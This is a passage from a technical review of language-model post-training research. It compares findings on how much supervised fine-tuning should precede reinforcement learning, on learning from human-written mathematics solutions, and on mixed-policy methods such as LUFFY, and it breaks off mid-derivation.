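Companies often give the two stages to separate teams, and the SFT team hands over whichever checkpoint scores best. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU-hours to test whether this is a good way to choose a checkpoint. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics solutions written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied GRPO and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

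Repeating the same demonstrations could make the score after SFT a misleading guide to the score after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving for four epochs of SFT, but training for more than two did not improve its accuracy after reinforcement learning. SFT also raised Qwen3-4B's score far above the base model's, yet reinforcement learning gave worse results from the fine-tuned versions than from the base model. With the same SFT compute, however, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

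Models trained on easy examples, those with the shortest solutions, improved quickly during SFT, probably because short solutions resemble what they would have written anyway. After reinforcement learning, they did worse than models trained on a random selection. Qwen3-4B achieved its best final result after SFT on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions, so SFT itself did not cause its weaker results.

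Kang and colleagues propose pass@64 and the loss on demonstrations held out from training as better predictors than pass@1. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the predictor puts the models in exactly the right order.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
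| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because each selection of examples had its own kind of held-out text. Predicting the final score is harder than predicting how the models rank. For Mistral with varying examples and epochs, pass@1 explained 29 percent of the variation in final accuracy, pass@64 explained 57 percent and held-out loss 79 percent. Pass@64 and held-out loss did much better than pass@1, but each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The table also leaves out Qwen3, the model for which SFT scores were most misleading.

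Aphale and Liu found a similar reversal in programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training for 5.8 epochs instead of 1 raised pass@1 from 15.1 to 18.7 percent but lowered the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning from 80.6 to 48.1 percent. The true difference may be much smaller, because in a fuller evaluation, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7 percent for the 1-epoch model and 55.3 percent for the 5.8-epoch model. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, which had a pass@1 of at least 35 percent before reinforcement learning, showed no reversal.

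The pattern also appears in an agent that navigates an app by clicking icons. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) built a simulated app and used a program to generate demonstrations from a map of its screens. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, for one to five epochs and started reinforcement learning from each version. The one-epoch version began with a lower reward but learned faster and leveled off at the highest reward. However, the comparison uses the reward for single clicks, so it doesn't show whether the agent would reach its destination more often.

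### Ceiling and plasticity

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that SFT should continue until it is saturated. They describe accuracy during reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve. Leaving out an offset that a few of their fits need, accuracy after an amount $x$ of reinforcement-learning compute is

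$$P(x) = P_{\text{sft}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{sft}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the accuracy after SFT, and $A$ is the ceiling, the accuracy the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. Plasticity is the most that reinforcement learning can add, $A - P_{\text{sft}}$. For the paper's best checkpoint, $P_{\text{sft}}$ was 77.3 and $A$ was 84.0, so plasticity was 6.7 points. With $C$ at 16 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), the curve reaches 80.65 after 16 exaFLOPs and about 83.3 after 64.

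The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and switched to reinforcement learning at a dozen different points. These are seven of them:

| Epochs of SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Plasticity | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
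| 6 | 77.7 | 5.4 | 83.1 |
| 7.8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Between 0.4 and 4 epochs, accuracy after SFT rose by 5.4 points and plasticity fell by 2.1, so the ceiling rose by 3.3 points, from 80.7 to 84.0. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend switching to reinforcement learning in the "stable regime", where the held-out loss is within 2 percent of its minimum. They describe switching earlier as consistently worse, but the fitted ceiling after only 0.2 epochs (top row) was 82.5, higher than at 0.4 or 1.

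The ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, not measured. The curves were off by an average of 0.86 points on data kept out of the fits, and their estimates for unlimited compute are presumably less certain. A one-point difference between ceilings therefore means little. Measured scores were also higher when the switch came in the stable regime. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, Llama3.2-3B reached 70.4 from the stable regime and 65.5 from the best earlier switch. For Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 55,000 solutions, the scores were 79.8 and 78.8. But short runs favor the model that starts with the higher score. The early 14-billion-parameter checkpoint began 2.9 points behind and finished 1.0 behind, so it might have caught up in a longer run.

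Too much SFT also hurt performance in these experiments. Training for about 30 epochs on 102,000 easy problems raised the held-out loss more than 10 percent above its minimum. The model's plasticity, meaning its capacity to improve during RL, collapsed, and the best performance it could reach after RL also fell.

More data raised the ceiling. The highest fitted ceiling was about 77 with 1,000 solutions, 79.7 with 102,000, 82.6 with 220,000 and 84.0 with 889,000. Part of this trend could be luck, since the largest dataset had twelve switching points and so twelve chances of a high estimate. But luck can't explain all of it, because the set of 220,000 solutions had a higher ceiling than the set of 102,000 despite having three switching points rather than five. Harder problems also raised the ceiling. With 102,000 solutions each, the highest ceiling was 82.8 for hard problems and 78.8 for easy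 ones. However, the hard solutions were almost four times as long, so the model also trained on far more text.

Datasets with a lower minimum held-out loss tended to have a higher best ceiling (correlation −0.92). Ding and colleagues could compare the datasets this way because they used the same 199 held-out DeepSeek-R1 solutions for all of them. They leave open whether any of this holds for demonstrations written by people.

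### Eight wrong sums

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, asked whether demonstrations need to be correct. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with solutions written by people. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted mistakes of these types into the human solutions and carried each error through to the final answer. For example, 12 × 3/2 = 18 became 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

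The researchers placed the mistake in the first or last calculation and corrupted between 10 and 100 percent of the examples. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 sets of demonstrations, including one uncorrupted set. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set, then trained each model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers.

After SFT alone, average pass@2 was 43.6 percent with clean solutions and 13.8 percent when all the solutions were corrupted. After GRPO, the average was about 60 percent at every level of corruption. The lowest score after SFT was almost zero, while the lowest score after GRPO was only 1.8 points below that of the version trained on clean solutions. The correlation between scores before and after GRPO was practically zero, partly because nearly all the final scores were the same, leaving no differences to predict.

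An even smaller set of demonstrations worked better. It contained eight three-line additions that a program generated in the required format, all of them wrong (e.g. 655 + 115 = 26). Training on these led to a final pass@2 of 69.3 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for the full set of human solutions and 35.0 percent for GRPO without SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from SFT and the reasoning from reinforcement learning.

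Eight examples are clearly better than none here, but the ranking is less certain. Eight correct additions led to only 60.9 percent, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would work better than right ones, so chance probably accounts for some of the 8-point gap. The evaluation also accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. A model that hadn't learned the marker would fail even with the right number, which puts GRPO without SFT at a disadvantage. At pass@32, GRPO without SFT reached 80.1 percent, less than 10 points behind the other versions, so it could evidently solve most of the problems in the right format, though not reliably.

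### Why the recommendations differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing studies that repeated their training data different numbers of times. Ding and colleagues' best checkpoint on their largest dataset had trained on each of 889,000 solutions about four times, while Aphale and Liu's model trained on each of 5,000 examples almost six times. A small set is easier to memorize, and Ding and colleagues' results with 1,000 solutions show the effect that Kang and colleagues warn about. Between the first and fourth epochs, accuracy after SFT rose from 68.6 to 74.1, while the fitted ceiling fell from 77.0 to 76.4. That drop is within the fitting error, but the ceiling fell with every additional epoch.

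The number of epochs alone is a poor guide. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model was ready for reinforcement learning after 8 epochs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After one epoch, it called tools often but without an effective strategy. After 16, it had a higher pass@1 than after 8, but reinforcement learning from that checkpoint failed. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning started to work well only from checkpoints with at least 2,000 steps of SFT, and further SFT did no harm.

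The base model matters at least as much. OLMo-2-1B already answered 22 percent of GSM8K problems correctly before any of this training, so it mainly needed to learn a format for its answers. Llama3.2-3B scored 2.1 percent on Ding and colleagues' harder benchmarks. Its score rose to 3.0 percent with reinforcement learning alone, 25.0 percent with SFT on 1,000 solutions followed by reinforcement learning, and 70.4 percent when the SFT used 889,000 solutions. A thousand solutions are surely enough to teach a format, so the larger set must have added something else. Misra and colleagues trained with GRPO for 40,000 steps and Ding and colleagues for 200 in the Llama experiment, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, SFT on eight wrong sums would probably not be enough for a model that rarely gets a problem right.

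The reinforcement-learning algorithm can also change the result. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, accuracy from the same saturated SFT checkpoint collapsed with plain GRPO but rose steadily to 78.1 when they discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong, as DAPO does. A checkpoint that seems over-trained with one algorithm may therefore be usable with another.

More SFT usually raises the model's score at the start of RL but reduces how much RL can improve it, so the final score depends on which changes faster. When the dataset is large and varied and the base model is weak, the final score keeps rising through a long period of SFT. It starts to fall much earlier if the dataset is small or the model can already do the task, because the loss of variety in the model's outputs soon outweighs the higher starting score.

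### What to measure before paying for reinforcement learning

Trying every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In the app-navigation experiments, SFT took 3 to 4 GPU-hours and the single-click reinforcement learning took about 48. Kang and colleagues' longest reinforcement-learning runs took five days each on a machine with eight GPUs.

Monitoring the training loss takes no extra computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends moving to reinforcement learning once the SFT loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens flatten. A smooth curve also helps rule out faulty data or code before that more compute-intensive stage. However, the training loss can't be used to detect over-training, because it keeps falling as the model memorizes the training examples. Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model, for example, had a training loss of 0.002.

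Held-out loss does reflect over-training and takes almost as little compute to measure. Kang and colleagues use it to discard checkpoints that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is riskier. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies agents that learn from a teacher model's attempts. In 10 of its 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Accuracy was measured before any reinforcement learning, so these results don't show which checkpoint would have been the better starting point for it.

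Pass@64 requires many samples but no further training. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.016 and a pass@64 of 0.69. Pass@64 thus gives a lot of weight to rare successes that reinforcement learning might make common, but it can give them too much. For Aphale and Liu's smaller model, pass@64 stayed between 90 and 93 percent at every checkpoint, although the results after reinforcement learning differed. A group of eight rollouts on the problem above would often contain no success. It therefore makes sense to also count how many groups in the same samples contain both passes and failures, using the prompts and sampling settings planned for reinforcement learning.

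Entropy showed some of what pass@64 missed. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, it fell from 0.227 after one epoch to 0.120 after 5.8 epochs, and lower entropy generally went with worse results. In one run, though, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9-epoch one and still ended up worse. Aphale and Liu therefore also track entropy early in reinforcement learning, so they can stop a failing run. Their warning threshold of 0.18 comes from a single model and would need to be checked before being used on others.

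A developer who needs to predict the final score, and not just a ranking, has to do a few complete runs. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of some runs and used it to predict the rest. When they fitted three runs and averaged the predictions from held-out loss and pass@64, the averaged predictions explained 86 percent of the variation among the remaining Llama models, but only 61 percent for Mistral.

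If the only available checkpoint is over-trained, it may still be usable. Liu and colleagues average its weights with those of the base model, for example in equal parts, and then restore the base model's values in the neurons that contribute most to over-confident predictions. Reinforcement learning gave better results on mathematics and agent tasks when it started from the repaired models than when it started from the over-trained ones.

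## Why human-written solutions are hard to learn from

Ding and colleagues' advice is based on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it may not apply to demonstrations written by people. In most direct comparisons, a model learns less from correct solutions by good mathematicians than from solutions written by another model, and training on the human solutions sometimes leaves the model worse than before.

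### What a written solution leaves out

For the problem of finding the largest whole number $n$ for which $n+10$ divides $n^3+100$, the left column gives a complete, correct solution, and the right column adds the reasoning someone would need to find it.

| Written solution | Expanded reasoning |
|---|---|
| $n^3+100=(n+10)(n^2-10n+100)-900$ | Try small cases. 11 doesn't divide 101, but 12 divides 108, so $n=2$ works. That gives no upper limit. Is $n^3+100$ close to a multiple of $n+10$? A sum of cubes would be one: $n^3+1000=(n+10)(n^2-10n+100)$. The expression is 900 less than that. |
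| So $n+10$ divides 900 | $n+10$ divides the product, so it divides the whole expression only if it also divides 900. Check with $n=2$: 12 does divide 900. |
| $n=890$ | The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, so $n+10=900$. |

A reader can check the first line on the left by multiplying out the brackets, but the line doesn't explain where the 900 came from, which its writer already knew. A model trained on the left column learns to write the identity right after the problem, without first writing out the steps to find it. On a new problem, it will probably write a false line of the same form.

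Experts write solutions for human readers, so they leave gaps that those readers can fill in. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls these gaps didactic shortcuts. Written solutions also lack the failed attempts and checks that reasoning models rely on.

Human-written solutions tend to be improbable under the model, and SFT updates the model most strongly on improbable tokens. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of solution to hard competition problems by the probability Qwen3-4B-Instruct assigned to them. The reference solutions, written by people or by Google's Gemini, were the least probable, lower even than DeepSeek-R1's output.

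In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written solutions as training data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on solutions to problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. Accuracy reached 17 percent with human solutions and 23 percent with correct solutions from a larger Gemma model. It reached 19 percent even with solutions from the larger model that ended in wrong answers. The loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human text and just under 0.6 on both kinds of model text.

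But probable text isn't enough. When the larger model deliberately wrote nonsense, with invented formulas and false lemmas, the starting loss was also 0.59, but accuracy fell to 8 percent. The ordinary wrong solutions presumably helped because many of their steps were sound.

Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. This raised accuracy from 17 to 20 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30 to 37 percent for a 9-billion-parameter one. Yet the paraphrases were hardly more probable than the originals, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) falling only from 4.00 to 3.87. Something else, perhaps a more uniform style, may be contributing to the improvement.

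### Asking people to write down their reasoning

An obvious remedy is to have people write out the missing steps. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, using 50 competition problems from an online forum. The volunteers, former competitors who had become students, professors and engineers, documented their thinking in detail and were told not to imitate the style of reasoning models.

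The team then revised the solutions three times. Version 2 divided each into marked phases, including "But wait..." for when the solver hit an obstacle. Version 3 added simple special cases, a technique the team knew from teaching. Version 4 put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. Finally, a language model edited version 4 to add more signs of reflection.

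For comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solved the same 50 problems, and the team kept one correct solution to each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set and tested both resulting models on 256 problems from two American competitions.

| Training solutions (50 in each set) | Average tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
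| Human, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited by a model following instructions | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by a model also shown reasoning traces | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

Three rounds of human revision did not help. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4 percent when its prompt contained 20 reasoning traces, about the same as after training on the human solutions.

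Length doesn't explain why the model learned more from QwQ's solutions than from the human-written ones, since QwQ's were only slightly longer than those in version 4. Correctness doesn't explain it either, because training on 50 QwQ solutions with wrong answers still gave an accuracy of 21.2 percent. Phrases such as "but wait" also weren't the reason, since accuracy was still 18.7 percent with the ten most common ones removed. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made the human set hard to learn from, but they did not test this by having one person write all 50 solutions. QwQ also comes from the same family as the model they trained, so its text was probably closer to what that model would write.

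Du and colleagues used only fifty examples, and they still think carefully prepared human reasoning could work. They also stopped after SFT, and adding reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. In Misra and colleagues' experiments on school-level problems, reinforcement learning erased most of the differences between good and bad demonstrations.

### Using the solution as a hint

Reference-guided fine-tuning (ReGFT) leaves the human solution out of the training targets and uses it only to help the model find a solution of its own. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and OmniMath, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems with reference solutions. The procedure has four steps:

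1. Sample 16 responses to each problem and select the problems with less than 25 percent accuracy.
2. Sample more responses with the first 80 percent of the reference solution's sentences in the prompt. The model may follow the ideas in this hint but has to solve the problem from the beginning. The part held back usually contains the answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on correct responses to these problems, both with and without hints.
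4. Start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, using DAPO.

With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved about 260 problems, or 5.9 percent of the set, only when given hints. It solved another 3.6 percent only with ordinary sampling. The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts per prompt.

| Training before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
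|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| ReGFT | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

Wu and colleagues show in a graph that SFT directly on the reference solutions gave substantially weaker results, both before and after reinforcement learning. This comparison matters more than most of the evidence on human solutions because it measures results after both stages and shows that reinforcement learning did not remove the disadvantage. However, the reference solutions printed in the paper begin by restating the problem in very similar words, so a model may have edited the human originals.

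The benefit of the hints is less certain. ReGFT beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points. Even 2.9 points is less than one question on a 30-question AIME. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 helped more, adding 3.7 to 6.2 points without any SFT.

Yang and colleagues take even less from the reference solution. In their method, the model compares its own failed attempt with the reference, finds the first mistake and writes one replacement step. SFT then covers only the model's text up to the mistake, plus the replacement step. They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. With 32 new attempts per problem, the model solved 80 problems when it continued from the replacement step and 29 when it continued from the mistake. The average success rate was still only 1.6 percent.

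### Rewriting a whole dataset

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every example, easy or hard. The model attempts each problem ten times, and one of its correct solutions replaces the demonstration. If every attempt fails, the model reads the full reference solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. The original demonstration stays in the dataset only if those attempts fail too.

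For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 48,000 problems, the model produced 60 percent of the final solutions unaided, 24 percent came from retelling, and 16 percent came from the original data. Training on the rewritten data instead of the original raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 23.2 to 30.3 percent with ordinary SFT, and from 36.6 to 42.0 percent with a version of dynamic fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT on the original data lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15.4 to 11.4 percent, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it from 15.4 to 19.1 percent.

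This is weaker evidence about human writing than it seems. The demonstrations came from NuminaMath-CoT, whose solutions a language model had already rewritten. Most of the replacements were also for problems the model could solve without help. Where it needed the reference, retelling raised the average log-probability of a solution only from −281 to −259, compared with a rise from −184 to −83 where the model used its own solution. Retelling still seems to help. With dynamic fine-tuning, using only the model's unaided solutions gave 38.8 percent, and adding the retold ones gave 42.0 percent.

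### Expanding an expert's solution

A model that can read the solution may also write a derivation that only appears to lead to it. In the divisibility problem, it might assert that the remainder is 900 because the solution contains that number. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalization shortcut. Their method, distribution aligned imitation learning (DAIL), first expands the expert's solution and then tries to keep the model from learning such shortcuts.

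The expansion uses two copies of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy with the expert solution in its prompt, and the student has only the problem. When reasoning models write as the teacher, they tend to mention the expert solution, and they check their work less. For these models, the student therefore proposes each token, and the teacher replaces any token to which it gives a probability below 0.8. In one analysis, the expanded solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

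Training then uses a third version of the model, the negative reference. Its prompt contains the numbers and expressions from the expert's solution, including the final answer if there is one, but none of the reasoning between them. It therefore tends to jump from result to result. At each token of the expanded solution, the student minimizes

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big) - \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{negative}}\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

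The first term moves the student towards the teacher, and the second moves it away from the negative reference. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to begin a justification or jump to the next result, while the negative reference jumps 90 percent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the student begins a justification 56 percent of the time. The second term has a small effect on each token, but it applies to every token.

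In the first experiment, Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts. Members of an online mathematics community had written the solutions.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
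| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

SFT directly on the human solutions made the model worse. With DAIL, the model could solve more problems given many attempts, but it was no more accurate on a single attempt. The DAIL-trained model might be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but Mendes and colleagues did not test this. The expansion seems to matter more than the negative reference, since adding the negative reference to the teacher term raised pass@128 on BeyondAIME's 100 problems from 44 percent to 46 percent.

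The second experiment used 669 Olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. Ordinary RLVR can't use proof problems like these. After training with DAIL, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did about as well as the original models while using half as many reasoning tokens. The expanded text of each solution stopped after 256 tokens, so the models trained only on the opening, which establishes the approach.

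The method needs a model that can follow the expert. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing from the 417 AIME problems.

### What rewriting does to human style

These methods make human knowledge learnable by replacing most of the human's words. This may not matter in competition mathematics, where the developer mainly wants correct answers. It matters a great deal when the demonstration is a programmer's bug fix and the developer wants similar patches. A model that reads the one-line fix for the faulty loop and then solves the problem "in its own way" may rewrite the whole function. If the rewrite passes the tests, it replaces the human's patch in the training data. The evaluations of ReGFT, DAIL and Zhao and colleagues' rewriting did not measure whether the model's responses still resembled the human ones. Paraphrasing changes the text less, but it still replaces a person's phrasing with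 a model's.

Model developers can avoid this problem by treating reasoning and finished work as separate things to learn. A published proof may be an excellent example of how to present a proof, even though it is a poor record of how someone found it. A patch or a short story usually contains no record of how it was made. Developers want the model to learn its wording, and the reasoning can come from another source.

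SFT on answers without reasoning traces can make a reasoning model stop producing them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate trace. Qwen3-8B eventually produced no usable traces on chemistry questions, although its accuracy on them kept rising. It also lost traces on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where only 60 percent of its responses still had a complete one. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80 percent overall but 98 percent among responses with a complete trace, so the model could still reason well when it produced one.

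A simple remedy is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that training doesn't encourage the model to skip it. This largely preserved reasoning on mathematics and code in Qwen3-8B but worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which often left its traces unfinished. Damani and colleagues instead hide the trace when they judge whether a response resembles human work.

Researchers can also keep the finished text and invent the reasoning that might have led to it. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, did this for 16,000 writing tasks. The texts included stories from an online forum, passages from classic books and responses from existing datasets. A language model drafted a plan for each text and then revised it piece by piece, keeping the version that made the finished text most probable. The plan then served as the reasoning trace and the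 original text as the response.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples and on reasoning traces from other fields scored 87.5 on a set of long-form writing tasks judged by GPT-4o. It scored 84.5 when trained on first-draft plans and 73.7 when trained without the writing examples. Dropping the writing examples removed both the human texts and the plans, so the lower score doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model's prose was closer to human writing.

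Researchers have also reconstructed how other kinds of finished work were made. *Understanding by Reconstruction* does this for software, recreating the planning, the order in which files were written and the tool use. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing, human annotators worked backwards from finished articles to a plausible prompt and the author's likely decisions about structure, style and revision. A model won't necessarily be able to learn from reasoning that people reconstruct, since Du and colleagues' volunteers were reconstructing their own reasoning.

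## Adding demonstrations to the reinforcement learning update

In the pipelines described so far, a model learns from demonstrations in one stage and from its own checked answers in another. Developers have to decide when to switch, and once reinforcement learning begins, a problem on which every rollout fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update. Mixed-policy methods avoid the switch by using demonstrations during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 generated nearly all the demonstrations in the experiments below, so the results are about imitating another model rather than people.

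### A weighted sum of the two losses

The simplest method adds an SFT loss to the reinforcement-learning loss in every update. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, write the sum as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where the weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\mu = 0$ this is plain GRPO, and at $\mu = 1$ it is SFT. The standard pipeline is the special case in which $\mu$ starts at 1 and later drops to 0.

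The idea was used earlier in games and robotics. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (2017) added a supervised loss on human play to the reinforcement learning loss for Atari games. In the same year, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG) trained a simulated robot hand with a policy gradient plus an imitation term on human demonstrations, and reduced the weight of that term during training.

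Zhang and colleagues argue that language models are a harder case because imitation can disrupt useful behavior a pre-trained model already has, and a long reasoning trace can differ at many tokens from what the model would write.

A small calculation shows why a fixed $\mu$ causes trouble. Suppose the model can write a solution in its own style or in the style of the demonstrations, which it uses with probability $q$, and suppose it is 20 percentage points less accurate in the unfamiliar style. Leaving out GRPO's division by the spread, reinforcement learning pushes the logit of the demonstrations' style down by $0.2\,q(1-q)$. SFT pushes it up by $1-q$, whether or not the style works for this model. The two pushes balance at

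$$q = \frac{\mu}{0.2\,(1-\mu)}$$

With $\mu = 0.02$, the model ends up using the demonstrations' style 10 percent of the time, which gives it little chance to improve at that style. With $\mu = 0.1$, it ends up using the style 56 percent of the time and keeps switching between two ways of working. With $\mu$ above about 0.17, it always uses the demonstrations' style, even though this makes it less accurate.

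Zhang and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 on a model already tuned to follow instructions. The two larger weights hurt performance. The smallest did less harm but did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone. A base model's reward, however, rose steadily at a fixed weight of 0.1, presumably because the model had no settled style for the demonstrations to disrupt.

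The evidence on the plain sum conflicts even for base models. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reinforcement-learning loss on seven rollouts per problem and an SFT loss on one DeepSeek-R1 solution. The model averaged 40.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 percent for reinforcement learning alone. Its responses grew even longer than the demonstrations, which increased the compute needed for rollouts. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the same base model and used the same collection of DeepSeek-R1 solutions, but found that an equally weighted sum clearly beat reinforcement learning alone. The sum's sensitivity to its settings may explain the disagreement, but the cause is hard to identify because the *SRFT* experiment was preliminary and Yan and colleagues do not state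 the weight they used.

### LUFFY: a demonstration among the rollouts

LUFFY, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, has no separate SFT loss. It puts the demonstration into the GRPO group as if it were one of the model's own rollouts. For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 becomes the eighth. The verifier's rewards for all eight go into the average. Yan and colleagues subtract that average but don't divide by the spread, which gives these advantages:

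| Passing rollouts (of 7) | Group average | Advantage of the demonstration and of passing rollouts | Advantage of failing rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | none fail |

With the demonstration in the group, the model can learn even when every rollout fails. The demonstration's advantage shrinks as the model improves, and reaches zero when the model solves the problem every time. This happens without a schedule because the advantage is measured against a baseline, which ordinary SFT lacks. The SFT term in a weighted sum would keep its full weight unless a schedule reduced it.

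The policy did not write the demonstration, so the policy gradient needs a correction called importance sampling. It multiplies each token's contribution by the probability the policy gives the token, divided by the probability the writer gave it. Here the writer is DeepSeek-R1, which divides text into tokens differently from the policy, and public collections of its solutions don't include the probabilities. Yan and colleagues therefore set the writer's probability to 1 for every token. This halves the weight of a token to which DeepSeek-R1 gave probability 0.5.

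With that assumption, the weight on a token's gradient is $p$, the policy's own probability for the token, as in dynamic fine-tuning. Training therefore mostly reinforces the parts of the demonstration that the model would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues found that the model's entropy then fell much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose quickly at first but soon leveled off, and ended up about the same as with reinforcement learning alone.

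### The shaping function

Yan and colleagues' remedy is to replace $p$ in the objective with a shaping function:

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+c}, \qquad c = 0.1$$

The gradient of $f(p)$ is $f'(p)\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, so the weight on the token's log-probability gradient becomes

$$f'(p)\,p = \frac{c\,p}{(p+c)^2}$$

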